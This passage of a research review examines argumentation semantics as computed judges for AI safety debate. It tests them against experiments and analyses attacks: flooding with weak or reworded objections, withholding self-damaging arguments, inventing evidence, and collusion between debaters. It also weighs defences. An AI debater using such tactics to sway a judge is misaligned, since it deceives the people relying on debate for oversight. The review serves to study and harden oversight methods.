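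Part of the remaining gain may come from combining two models. When DeepSeek supplied all the numbers, Qnt-Arg scored 0.9 points more than DeepSeek's direct answers, but less than DeepSeek reasoning step by step (75.62%) or voting five times (76.44%). When the decision model supplied all the numbers, Qnt-Arg scored half a point less than the decision model alone. Han and colleagues found that averaging the two models' direct predictions did worse than Qnt-Arg, but they don't say by how much.

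The best evidence in favour of the semantics comes from holding the arguments fixed and changing how the final decision is made:

| Final decision, using the same arguments | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 78.41% |
| DeepSeek, given credibility ratings and the results of grounded semantics | 75.39% |
| DeepSeek, given the graph, ratings and starting estimate | 75.07% |
| DeepSeek, given only the text of the arguments | 73.92% |
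| Majority of speakers for or against | 71.82% |

Using the graph, DF-QuAD scored 3.3 points higher than DeepSeek. But DeepSeek was also given the decision model's estimate and did worse than that estimate alone, so DF-QuAD's advantage may come partly from staying closer to a good starting estimate. The second row does not test grounded semantics as a judge, because DeepSeek could ignore the list of accepted arguments.

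Adding a second layer of arguments tripled their number but barely improved accuracy, yielding only two more right answers. In a graph with one layer, every argument directly supports or attacks the root claim, so none of them is attacked or needs defending. Semantics since Dung's have been designed around defending arguments against their attackers, but in these tests nearly all the benefit came from adding a weighted tally of pros and cons to a model's initial assessment.

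How a system writes its arguments mattered more. The version of Qnt-Arg with a neutral start and combined ratings scored 7.7 points higher than ArgLLM, although both use the same semantics and starting strength. The main difference is that Qnt-Arg wrote its arguments from the speakers' points of view, while ArgLLM generated its own arguments for and against the claim.

### Learning from human verdicts

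A fixed semantics does not account for what a particular jury values, so some researchers have trained part of the system on past decisions. An early attempt by Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues used the 29 Catalan tournament debates. The side in favour won 18 of them. They trained on 23 debates, tested on six, and repeated the experiment three times.

| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.55 |
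| Count of accepted arguments, preferred semantics | 0.53 |
| Count of accepted arguments, naive semantics | 0.48 |
| Neural network on the whole argument graph | 0.33 |
| Preferred semantics, then neural network | 0.52 |
| Naive semantics, then neural network | 0.64 |

Naive semantics selects the largest possible sets of arguments that don't attack one another, without requiring the sets to defend their members. It gave the best result with the neural network, probably because it supplied more training data rather than because of its logic. Each set served as a training example, and naive semantics produced 471 sets, while preferred semantics produced 32. The researchers compare the effect to data augmentation, creating extra training examples from the same data. Each run had only six test debates, so a single debate makes a large difference to the score.

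A more direct approach is to train the semantics itself. *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates* (Pireaud, David and colleagues, 2026) does this with 600 debates between two people or between a person and GPT-4. Participants had rated their agreement with the topic from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The topic is the root claim of the graph. Its base strength is the participant's first rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and its final strength is a prediction of the second rating.

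A language model scored each statement on ten properties, such as clarity and emotional appeal, and each relation on seven. Training then adjusted how much each property counted and how strongly the arguments affected one another. In the formula that best predicted whether participants would change sides, only the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker of each argument count. If z is the difference between their contributions, the argument's strength moves this fraction of the way towards 1 or 0:

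h(z) = z^w / (1 + z^w)

Training sets the exponent w. With w = 2, the fraction is the one used in quadratic energy semantics. For z = 0.5 in favour of the topic, a participant who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.6 if w is 2 and at 0.67 if w is 1, so here the same argument moves the participant further when w is lower.

The trained semantics correctly predicted whether a participant would move between "against", "neutral" and "for" in 72.2% of 90 test cases. Always predicting no change would have been right in 61.1%. The best fixed semantics that used all the properties reached 64.4%, as did the best of four language models reading the transcript. A fixed semantics that used only one property for each statement and one for each relation reached 71.1%, one test case short of the trained version, but this was the best result from trying all 70 pairs of properties. Two experts in argumentation averaged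 62% on a sample of 25 debates.

The improvement over always predicting no change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). The 72.2% was also the best test result from hundreds of combinations of formulas, so luck probably contributed. When Pireaud and colleagues retrained the winning combination from ten random starting points, it averaged 65.0%. Errors in the graphs may also have lowered the results. The kappa for agreement between the experts and the model that drew the arrows was 0.44, compared with 0.61 among the experts.

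Even a very accurate version of this system would be a risky judge for training AI debaters. If emotional appeals change people's minds, a semantics trained on those changes will give such appeals weight, and debaters trained with that semantics as the judge will learn to make them.

### Debates with known answers

Experiments on questions with known answers have mostly used models as judges. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added competition mathematics to their earlier tests. In these tests, a weaker model judges a solution written by a stronger model, the proposer, with help from a critic. The critic is as capable as the proposer and may agree with the solution. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

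The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 60% of solutions were correct, a judge that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.375.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic, no rebuttals | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
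| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

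Full debate scored higher than consultancy in seven of the eight rows, but Elasky and colleagues find a clear improvement in only five. In one of the five, gpt-oss on maths, consultancy had lowered the judge's score below its "solution only" level, and debate only restored it. Where debate did help, it did so mostly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. In the earlier paper, Elasky and colleagues found that the share of wrong solutions judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones they rejected changed little.

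Judges relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions that defeated the critic were probably harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often just approved the critic's view. Rebuttals added little, as did the second layer of arguments in Qnt-Arg.

A computed judge would not escape this dependence on the critic. Suppose the root claim is "This solution is correct" and starts at 0.5, with the proposer's explanation as a supporter of strength u and the critique as an attacker of strength v. DF-QuAD gives:

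g = (1 − v) − (1 − u) = u − v

The solution wins if its explanation has a higher strength than the critique. DF-QuAD adds nothing to that comparison, so the verdict is only as accurate as the ratings. If a weak model rates a mistaken critique above the explanation of a correct solution because the critique sounds expert, DF-QuAD will reject the solution.

One commenter on the post objected that this was not adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer. The researchers accepted this and said they also want to test debates in which one side must lose. The distinction matters because AI debate is supposed to work even when a capable system tries to defend a falsehood.

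Han and colleagues also tested computed verdicts against the truth, using factual claims and passages retrieved from the web. ArgRAG, an earlier system, builds a graph from the passages, gives each a base strength of 0.5 and applies quadratic energy semantics. These are the results with ten passages per claim:

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reads the passages | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
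| Decision model reads the passages | 76.27% | 80.00% | 86.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| Qnt-Arg | 69.51% | 76.38% | 84.00% |
| DeepSeek, advised by grounded semantics | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |

Both computed verdicts were less accurate than the decision model on all three collections, and this was also true with five passages. Grounded semantics helped on CONFACT, where sources often conflict, but only as advice to a model that made the decision. These results count against computed verdicts on factual questions, but the tests used passages from web pages instead of debates. Nobody chose the passages to mislead the judge, and there was no chance to reply to objections.

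### The missing experiment

None of these studies used a semantics to judge debates in which one AI system defends the true answer and another defends a false one. ARGORA comes close, since it computes winners from discussions between models, but the models give their own opinions and none has to defend a falsehood. Using a semantics to judge such debates would test a hope described in *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, that assessing an argument's logical structure could sometimes be enough when its individual claims are too obscure for the judge to evaluate.

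Researchers could start with existing transcripts. Carro and colleagues have published 200 debates about 100 pairs of true and false statements, with the order of the speakers reversed in half of them. Several judges would then decide the same debates:

| Judge | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A model sees only the question | Measures what the model already believes |
| The same model reads the transcript | Provides the ordinary model judge for comparison |
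| The model builds and rates the graph, and DF-QuAD starts from 0.5 | Tests the arguments without the model's overall opinion |
| The same, starting from the model's answer to the question alone | Tests whether the arguments improve on that belief |
| Grounded semantics on the same graph | Tests a rule that ignores strengths |
| DF-QuAD with only the arguments that bear directly on the root claim | Tests whether replies to replies matter |
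| DF-QuAD on graphs that people have drawn | Separates errors in the graph from errors of the semantics |

The starting estimate has to be made before the debate. Qnt-Arg's estimate came from a model that had read the whole transcript, so a persuasive liar could have influenced it before the semantics was applied.

With 200 debates, researchers could detect only a large difference in accuracy between two judges. If the judges disagree in a tenth of debates, researchers need about 300 debates for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and about 4,000 for a 1.4-point difference, the size of Qnt-Arg's lead over the decision model.

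Tests of a computed judge should also vary the debaters' ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports some evidence that model judges become more accurate as the debaters become more capable. A computed judge would need to show the same trend. If its accuracy fell as the debaters improved, it would be least reliable for the systems that people most need help supervising.

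## Flooding the graph with spurious arguments and attacks

A debater that knows how a judge computes the verdict can choose arguments that exploit the calculation. One simple way is to flood the graph with weak or spurious arguments or attacks so that their number changes the verdict. Human debaters have a similar tactic called the gish gallop, which *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) lists as a fallacy and defines as overwhelming an opponent with as many arguments as possible, however inaccurate or weak.

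Con could flood the patch debate in three ways:

- Con raises many different weak objections, whose effects add up: the variable names are unclear, the comments are out of date, the programmer is new to the project.
- Con rewords one objection many times. "Nobody ran the test suite" comes back as "The patch is untested" and "There are no test results".
- Con raises more objections than Pro has room to answer.

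### One unanswered attack under grounded semantics

Under grounded semantics, a claim survives any number of attacks if accepted arguments attack every attacker, but a single unanswered attack defeats it. Overloading the opponent is therefore the most effective form of flooding here. If Con can make ten objections and Pro can answer only nine, Pro loses even if the tenth is trivial.

Rewording an objection can also work, because the program that builds the graph can miss attacks. Suppose Con makes the same objection in six different wordings and Pro answers it once. Pro's reply defeats all six versions only if the program records an attack from the reply on each of them. If the program records all of Con's attacks but catches each of Pro's with an independent probability of 0.9, it catches all six only 53% of the time.

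Adding a single argument can sometimes leave a graph with no accepted arguments. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2014), which studies the effects of adding one argument, calls a change "destructive" if some arguments were acceptable before it and none are afterwards. In the patch debate without the objection about the test suite (a3), grounded semantics accepts Pro's claim. Con could then say, "Nothing Pro says about this code is reliable." If the program records this as a mutual attack with Pro's points about the parser (a2) and the bounds check (s1), every argument has an attacker, so grounded semantics accepts nothing. Con then wins if Pro bears the burden of proof.

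Bistarelli, Santini and Taticchi (2018), in *On Looking for Local Expansion Invariants in Argumentation Semantics*, propose measuring a graph's robustness by the number of changes it can withstand before the acceptable sets of arguments change. They consider new attacks between existing arguments, but one could similarly count the new attackers that the root claim can withstand. Under grounded semantics, that number is zero if nobody replies to the attackers.

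### How weak attacks add up

Under DF-QuAD, each weak attacker takes away a fraction of what the others have left. If a claim has no supporters and n attackers of strength 0.1, then:

g = 0.9ⁿ − 1

final strength = base × 0.9ⁿ

One attacker of strength 0.8 reduces an argument to 20% of its base strength. Fifteen attackers of strength 0.1 reduce it to 20.6%, and sixteen reduce it to 18.5%.

In the patch debate, Pro's claim C also has a supporter, s1. With n extra attackers of strength 0.1:

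g = 0.736 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.3

Eight of these attackers lower C from 0.718 to 0.508, and Pro still wins, but a ninth lowers it to 0.493 and Con wins. Attacking the root claim takes the fewest attackers. Con would need ten to win by attacking s1 and fourteen by attacking a2.

These figures hold only if whoever rates the trivial objections recognises them as weak. Models tend to give all arguments similar, high scores, as Alfano and colleagues found in the carbon tax debate. If a model rated each trivial objection at 0.5, two would be enough to make Con win.

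Repetition works the same way, because DF-QuAD treats every node as a separate reason. Stating a3 six times, at 0.2 each, lowers C to 0.471.

Pro can respond by adding weak arguments too. After Con's nine weak attackers, a single supporter of strength 0.1 brings C back up to 0.508. If both sides keep adding weak arguments, the real ones gradually lose their effect on C. With twenty extra arguments of strength 0.1 on each side, g falls from 0.436 to 0.053, so C ends close to its base strength. If that base strength had been 0.4, C would have reached 0.66 without the floods but only 0.43 with them, so a number chosen before the debate would have decided the winner.

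Quadratic energy semantics adds strengths instead of multiplying them, so equal floods from both sides cancel exactly and leave the verdict unchanged. But a flood from only one side needs fewer arguments to do the same damage than it would if strengths were multiplied. The table gives the number of attackers of strength 0.1 needed to do at least as much damage as one strong attacker.

| Strength of the single attacker | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
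|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 10 |
| 1 | No number is enough | 10 |

Pro's lead in the patch debate was tiny under quadratic energy, at 0.502, and a single extra attacker of strength 0.1 reverses it.

GRASP, the ranking method of Misra and colleagues, also adds up attacks, so eight unanswered attacks of 0.1 lower an argument's score as much as one of 0.8. The rule for choosing the winner can make flooding even easier. An irrelevant remark that attacks nothing and that nothing attacks scores 1. If the judge adds up each side's scores, each such remark adds more to its side's total than a good argument that has met a serious objection.

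### Many weak attackers or one strong one

Researchers on argumentation have long debated how numbers should count. Amgoud and Ben-Naim, in *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks*, proposed semantics in which an attack weakens its target without killing it and the number of attackers has a great effect. Later work sets out principles that a semantics may or may not follow, two of which *Some Supplementaries to The Counting Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2015) states formally:

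- **Cardinality precedence:** if x has fewer attackers than y, x ranks above y.
- **Quality precedence:** if y has an attacker that ranks above every attacker of x, x ranks above y.

Suppose two weak objections attack x and one strong objection attacks y. Cardinality precedence ranks y above x, while quality precedence ranks x above y, so no semantics can satisfy both. *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2016) notes that several principles in the literature are incompatible.

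Cardinality precedence, which gives the number of attackers priority over their quality, helps a flooder most. Under it, two complaints about variable names would damage a claim more than one proof that the program still crashes. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes a semantics that favours the number of attackers, Card-based, and one that favours their quality, Max-based.

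Quality precedence prevents a flooder from gaining anything by adding weak attackers, but it also ignores evidence that does accumulate. Suppose five users each report that the patched program still crashes, and each report has a strength of 0.3. Their combined force is 0.3 if only the strongest attacker counts, and 0.83 under DF-QuAD. The graph is the same whether the users have different machines and don't know one another, which makes the higher figure more reasonable, or are all repeating the same rumour, which makes the lower one more reasonable.

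Many semantics compromise by allowing compensation, in which several weak attacks together can equal a strong one. In *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*, Doder, Amgoud and Vesic describe this compromise with two parameters, how weak an attack is and how many such attacks make up for a strong one. Under DF-QuAD, for example, sixteen attacks of 0.1 outweigh one of 0.8. Flooding therefore takes some effort under these semantics but is still possible, and the effort is small for an AI system that can write sixteen objections in a few seconds.

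Grounded semantics also has a numerical variant. In *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018), a claim can be accepted despite a fixed number of attackers that lack a sufficient answer. A judge that allowed two such attackers would no longer reject a claim because of one trivial objection. But it would also accept a claim with two fatal objections, and a flooder could still get a claim rejected just by adding a third attack.

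### Defences and their costs

The table shows four defences applied to the patch debate. In one column, Con adds nine different objections of strength 0.1, and in the other, Con states a3 six times instead of once.

| Defence | Nine weak objections | a3 stated six times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.493, Con wins | 0.471, Con wins |
| Con may attack C at most five times | 0.618, Pro wins | 0.538, Pro wins |
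| Merge duplicates | 0.493, Con wins | 0.718, Pro wins |
| Ignore arguments with a base strength below 0.15 | 0.718, Pro wins | 0.471, Con wins |
| Count only the strongest attacker | 0.75, Pro wins | 0.75, Pro wins |

A limit on the number of arguments is easy to enforce. Qnt-Arg, the debate method of Han and colleagues, has one built in. In the first layer, the model writes one argument for each speaker, and in each further layer it writes one support and one attack per speaker. The size of the graph therefore depends on the number of speakers and layers, so a speaker can't enlarge it by saying more. The limit probably reduces accuracy only slightly, since adding a second layer of arguments barely helped.

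If the number of arguments is limited, debaters trained to win would probably pack several objections into each one. A limit can also favour the wrong side, because a falsehood that takes one sentence to state may take several arguments to refute. Giving both sides the same limit doesn't prevent overloading. If each side has ten arguments and Con uses all ten to attack, Pro can answer them all only by using its own ten on replies, which leaves none for its own case. Pro could instead get one reply to each attack without it counting towards the limit, but the debate would then grow with the number of attacks Con makes. Another option is to make Con choose a single attack on which its whole case depends, much as the original AI debate proposal follows one path through the possible arguments. This prevents overloading, but Con can then no longer combine several partial reasons.

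Merging duplicates requires a program that can recognise them. Amgoud and David's *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity* uses an "adjustment function" to reduce the strengths of a group of attackers according to how similar they are, before the semantics combines them. This avoids having to choose between merging two arguments and counting both in full. Two identical attackers could then count as one, and two that partly overlap as more than one but less than two.

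Similarity is hard to measure. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had four language models debate 71 motions in six languages and compared every argument with the earlier ones. The main measure used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. On 200 labelled pairs, its correlation with human judgements of repetition was only 0.195. A language model that read the pairs did better, at 0.553. Some pairs were nearly identical in content even though one argument rebutted the other. A program that merged such a pair would delete the rebuttal, which could reverse the verdict under grounded semantics.

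Language also affected the measure. Across the English and Chinese debates taken together, 13.7% of the Chinese arguments scored in the most similar tenth, compared with 6.3% of the English ones. A program that merged everything above that cut-off would merge more than twice as large a share of the Chinese arguments. Translating the Chinese debates into English removed most of the gap in average similarity, so much of it seems to come from the language or the embeddings rather than the arguments themselves. Lai also tried telling the debaters to add something new in each turn, and similarity fell slightly in all six languages. However, such an instruction might encourage a debater to replace repetition with many new but weak points.

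A strength threshold removes weak arguments before they can add up. In the patch debate, a threshold of 0.15 deletes all nine of Con's extra objections. If Con could raise each one's rating to just above 0.15, six of them would be enough to win. A threshold also brings back the sudden jumps that DF-QuAD was designed to avoid, since a tiny change in an argument's rating can make it count fully or not at all.

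Neither flood in the table has any effect if only the strongest attacker counts, but the ratings contain errors, and every extra argument is another chance for one. Suppose a model mistakenly rates one trivial objection in twenty above 0.7, which is enough for Con to win under this rule. If Con adds twenty trivial objections and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is rated that highly. The rule also lets s1 outweigh any number of separate, moderately good objections. In the artificial graphs that Misra and colleagues used to test GRASP, a rule based only on the strongest attack broke 29.0% of the required ranking conditions, the most of any method tested, and a rule that only counted attackers broke 23.3%. Neither rule takes defence into account.

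### Charging for refuted arguments

Under DF-QuAD, a debater loses nothing by making a bad objection. If the opponent refutes it completely, its strength falls to zero and it doesn't change the verdict. A judge could instead lower a debater's score for every argument that the opponent refutes.

GRASP already has a mild version of this, since a claim scores higher after an objection to it is refuted than if nobody had objected. Ten refuted attacks of full weight would raise the score from 1 to about 1.17. This discourages Con from raising objections that Pro can easily answer, but it may also encourage Pro to raise weak objections to its own claim and refute them.

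A penalty for refuted arguments has no effect on objections that Pro has no room to answer, so it does little against overloading. It can also discourage useful arguments. An honest debater might notice a possible crash that it can't confirm, and a high penalty would make it safer to say nothing. The judge also has to determine which refutations are good, and if it accepts a false one, it penalizes an honest debater for a sound argument.

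The instructions for model debates in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) combine several rules of this kind. They penalise new arguments that ignore the opponent's points and discount a reply to an early argument if the reply first appears in the final speech. They also treat dropped arguments as conceded, which rewards overloading, but require an answer only to "major" opposing arguments. A sensible judge can decide case by case which arguments are major, but a computed judge would need a strength threshold or a model to do so.

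### Filtering the arguments and finding the attacks

The remaining option is to have a language model delete irrelevant or trivial arguments before the calculation. If the model deletes nine out of ten weak objections, Con needs to submit about ninety to get nine into the graph. But the model can delete good arguments too. In the patch debate, Pro needs both a2 and s1 to win, so a filter that wrongly deleted a tenth of Pro's arguments and none of Con's would make Pro lose 19% of the time even without a flood. The model could also delete arguments because it disagrees with them. People can check for this if the program keeps a list of deletions, although reading about eighty deleted objections takes time.

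Flooding also means the graph takes more work to build. GRASP scores every ordered pair of arguments, so n arguments require n × (n − 1) judgements. Doubling the number of arguments roughly quadruples the work, from 1,560 judgements for 40 arguments to 6,320 for 80. Misra and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest finding ways to skip unpromising pairs.

More pairs also mean more false arrows. At the 5% error rate from the *Twelve Angry Men* example, a debate with 100 arguments would gain about 250 false arrows, even if arrows ran only from later arguments to earlier ones. Some would hurt Pro and others Con, but under grounded semantics one false, unanswered attack on the root claim is enough for Con to win.

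If each argument has to name a single target, the work grows only in proportion to the length of the debate. The program would miss any attack that the debaters didn't declare, but they have an incentive to declare the ones that help them.

### How volume affects people and models

A human or model judge doesn't have to add up the arguments. An engineer who sees that the parser rejects empty input can disregard nine complaints about variable names, even if they can't state a general rule for doing so. But the number of arguments can still influence such a judge.

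In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, one of the four manipulations gave one side a wordier style and an extra supporting reason. Verdicts moved towards that side by 11.1 percentage points, the largest estimate of the four. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3, so the result for this manipulation alone is also compatible with no effect.

Some participants seemed able to resist the manipulation. Across all four manipulations, only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, but they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Participants who said they had focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other participants who explained their decision. These are correlations, and better judges may simply also be better at spotting manipulation and focusing on evidence, but the results fit the idea that people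 can learn to ignore padding.

Model judges differ in how they respond to padding. *Judging the Judges* compared answers with longer versions of them. On a scale where zero means no preference, three of the five models favoured the longer version, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one, with accuracies of 0.88 to 1.00. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore tell useful length from filler in single answers, but a flood of separate objections might affect them differently.

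There is little direct evidence on how well computed judges withstand flooding. The closest comes from fact-checking tests in which Han and colleagues gave each system five and then ten retrieved passages per claim. The lower-ranked passages were presumably less relevant on average. ArgRAG can't discount weaker passages because it gives every passage the same base strength.

| Method | Passages | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
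|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgRAG | 5 | 68.74% | 63.50% | 81.00% |
| ArgRAG | 10 | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| DeepSeek reads the passages | 5 | 76.92% | 76.50% | 84.42% |
| DeepSeek reads the passages | 10 | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |

ArgRAG became slightly less accurate on all three collections, while DeepSeek improved on two. The extra passages for those two evidently contained useful information, but ArgRAG didn't benefit from it. The differences are small, and nobody chose the passages to mislead the system, so a hostile debater could probably do more damage.

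Researchers could test this directly by taking debates with known answers and adding trivial objections, reworded copies of existing arguments or irrelevant remarks to the side defending the false answer. They could then count how many additions it takes to reverse each verdict, using the ratings a model actually gives the additions. For comparison, a model judge would read the same padded transcripts.

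## Incentives to withhold, invent or coordinate arguments

Besides flooding the graph with arguments, a debater can win by withholding one. In *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, Rahwan and Larson (2008) proposed studying such tactics with game theory. A semantics turns the arguments that self-interested agents submit into a set of accepted ones, much as an auction turns bids into a winner. Rahwan and Larson ask when a semantics is strategy-proof, meaning that each agent's best strategy is to reveal all its arguments, whatever the others do.

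### Winning by hiding an argument

*A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, 2009) models agents that each want grounded semantics to accept one focal argument. The agents submit their arguments all at once. In a debate, Pro's focal argument is the root claim.

In their example, four arguments form a chain: W attacks X, X attacks Y, and Y attacks Z. Ann has W and Z and wants Z accepted. Ben has only X and Cara has only Y, and each wants that argument accepted. If everyone reveals everything:

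F(∅) = { W }

F({ W }) = { W, Y }

Y attacks Z, so Ann loses. If she hides W:

F(∅) = { X }

F({ X }) = { X, Z }

Ann now wins because W defeats X, the only argument that could defeat Y. An argument indirectly attacks another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. W attacks Z only indirectly, through a path of three attacks.

The same chain can arise between two debaters. In the patch debate without the objection about the test suite, suppose Pro knows about the bulk import tool that skips the parser. That fact attacks Pro's own point about the parser, which attacks Con's objection, which attacks the root claim. Grounded semantics rejects the claim if Pro mentions the tool, but accepts it if Pro keeps quiet and Con doesn't know about the tool. Pro also has an incentive to keep quiet under DF-QuAD, where mentioning the tool at a strength of 0.9 would lower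 the claim's strength from 0.81 to 0.486.

Suppose agents can hide arguments but not invent them. Rahwan and colleagues prove that they have no reason to hide any if no agent's arguments attack that agent's own focal argument, directly or indirectly. This is because a new argument can remove an accepted one from the grounded extension only by attacking it directly or indirectly. The condition is not necessary, because if Ann also had an unattacked argument against Y, she could reveal W and still win.

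A well-informed debater will often fail this condition because it knows the weak points of its own case. In AI debate, the opponent is supposed to raise those points, so withholding them becomes dangerous when the opponent doesn't know them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found debate useful when the judge could not see the source text, but cautions that its experiments did not show that debate extracts everything the debaters know.

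Choosing another semantics doesn't remove the problem. Pan, Larson and Rahwan (2010) find in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that the same condition works for ideal semantics, which accepts the largest self-defending set contained in every preferred extension. If the judge instead picks one preferred extension at random, an agent can gain by hiding arguments even without an indirect attack. In one example, an agent raises its chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2 by hiding an argument. They prove that agents can't gain by hiding arguments from this judge if no chain of attacks, in any direction, connects an agent's other arguments to its focal argument. Other arguments that meet this condition would have no bearing on the debate's outcome.

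The incentive to withhold arguments also depends on the decision rule. A judge that counts accepted arguments would lead each agent to want as many of its own accepted as possible. Rahwan and Larson studied agents with this goal in an earlier paper. Such an agent can gain by hiding an argument that indirectly attacks another of its own, even if its main claim is safe.

### Inventing arguments

These results assume an external verifier that can check whether an agent really has the argument it puts forward and expels any agent caught inventing one. Rahwan and colleagues compare this to a court that discredits a witness for perjury.

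Without a verifier, there must also be no argument outside an agent's own set that directly or indirectly defends that agent's focal argument. Argument A defends argument B if a path with an even number of attacks leads from A to B, as when A attacks an objection to B. Under this condition, an agent has no reason to invent an argument, because no argument it lacks could help it.

Language models can almost always invent something. In the backup debate, Con objects that nobody has tried restoring files. Pro may have no evidence to the contrary, but it can still write, "Monday's log shows a complete restore." If the program accepts this sentence as an argument, the argument defeats the objection and defends the root claim. The second condition would require that no such sentence could enter the graph.

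Rahwan and colleagues define an agent's set as the arguments it is "capable of putting forward", so the sentence could count as part of Pro's set. On that reading, a language model's set contains nearly every argument, and the second condition holds easily. But the first condition fails, because the model can also write arguments against its own claim. Full disclosure would mean submitting every argument it could compose, true or false. For the theorem to be about honesty, the set must contain only arguments for which the debater has some real basis, and the judge needs a way to check that.

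A debate protocol can catch some invented evidence. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that dishonest debaters presented fake evidence based on misreadings of the task. It proposes a protocol that makes debaters quote their evidence and checks each quotation by exact match. This would expose an invented line in a restore log, for example, but not a genuine line that a debater misinterprets or a false claim that cites nothing.

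### Taking turns with private arguments

*Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) analyses a game that is closer to a debate. A proponent, P, wants one argument accepted, and an opponent, O, wants to prevent this. Each has arguments that the other can't see. They take turns adding any number of these to a public graph, and neither can retract an argument. After each turn, the semantics must favour the player who just moved, or that player loses.

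Debaters normally withhold some arguments, because the other side can use an argument against the debater who made it. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) borrows an example from a murder case. The accused explains an identity card found near the scene by saying that somebody stole it. Later he says that he was at a certain facility at the time. The prosecutor uses this alibi to rebut the earlier defence, replying that nobody can enter that facility without an identity card, so the card can't have been stolen.

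Saying as little as possible isn't always best either. Governatori and colleagues describe one game in which a player wins by playing a single argument and loses by playing everything, and another in which the reverse is true.

A player therefore has to search for the right combination, which is much harder than checking the result. The table gives the complexity of several tasks under grounded semantics, taken from Maher's 2020 paper and *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (Maher 2016).

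| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Check whether the graph favours a player | Polynomial time |
| Find a move that makes the graph favour a player | NP-complete |
| Check that a move contains no redundant arguments | coNP-complete |
| Find a sequence of moves that lets two colluding players fix the winner | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a strategy that beats an opponent whose arguments one knows | PSPACE-complete |

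Σ₂ᵖ is a complexity class that contains NP and is believed by most theorists to be larger. Thirty private arguments have more than a billion combinations, and a player can't assess them one at a time because one argument may undermine another.

A judge can thus verify a computed verdict quickly even when the debaters struggled to find their moves. But a debater that had the arguments to win may still lose because it didn't find the right combination. These are worst-case results, and a computer can easily try all 4,096 combinations of twelve arguments. For a language model, the harder part is probably thinking of the arguments, but in the game, the debaters already have them.

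### Losing on purpose

Maher studies two ways to corrupt the game. In espionage, one player secretly learns the other's arguments. In collusion, the two players agree who will win and try to make the result look like normal play.

His example of collusion has five arguments. The contents below are invented to fit the patch debate.

| Argument | Player | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | The patch fixes the crash | |
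| B1 | O | Empty input still crashes the program | A |
| C | P | The parser rejects empty input earlier | B1 |
| D | O | A bulk import tool skips the parser | C |
| B2 | O | The import tool no longer exists | D |

In normal play, P opens with A, O answers with B1, P replies with C, and O plays D. P has no answer and loses. To let P win, O plays B2 together with B1. P replies with C as before, but O can no longer use D, because B2 has already defeated it.

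O's extra move looks foolish or corrupt if O is expected to play to win, but it also looks candid. When all five arguments are presented, grounded semantics accepts B2, C and A, and *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) notes that A is acceptable in the full graph. The collusive game therefore ends with the verdict that the full set of arguments supports, while normal play ends with the opposite verdict because O withholds B2. Maher calls a player honest if it tries to win using only what the game has revealed, which is different from telling the judge everything.

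### Why redundant arguments may still pay

B2 did not help O on the turn when O played it. Maher proves that such redundant arguments never give a player an advantage. A move is minimal if no smaller part of it would have made the graph favour the player. For every move with redundant arguments, some minimal move does at least as well, whatever happens later.

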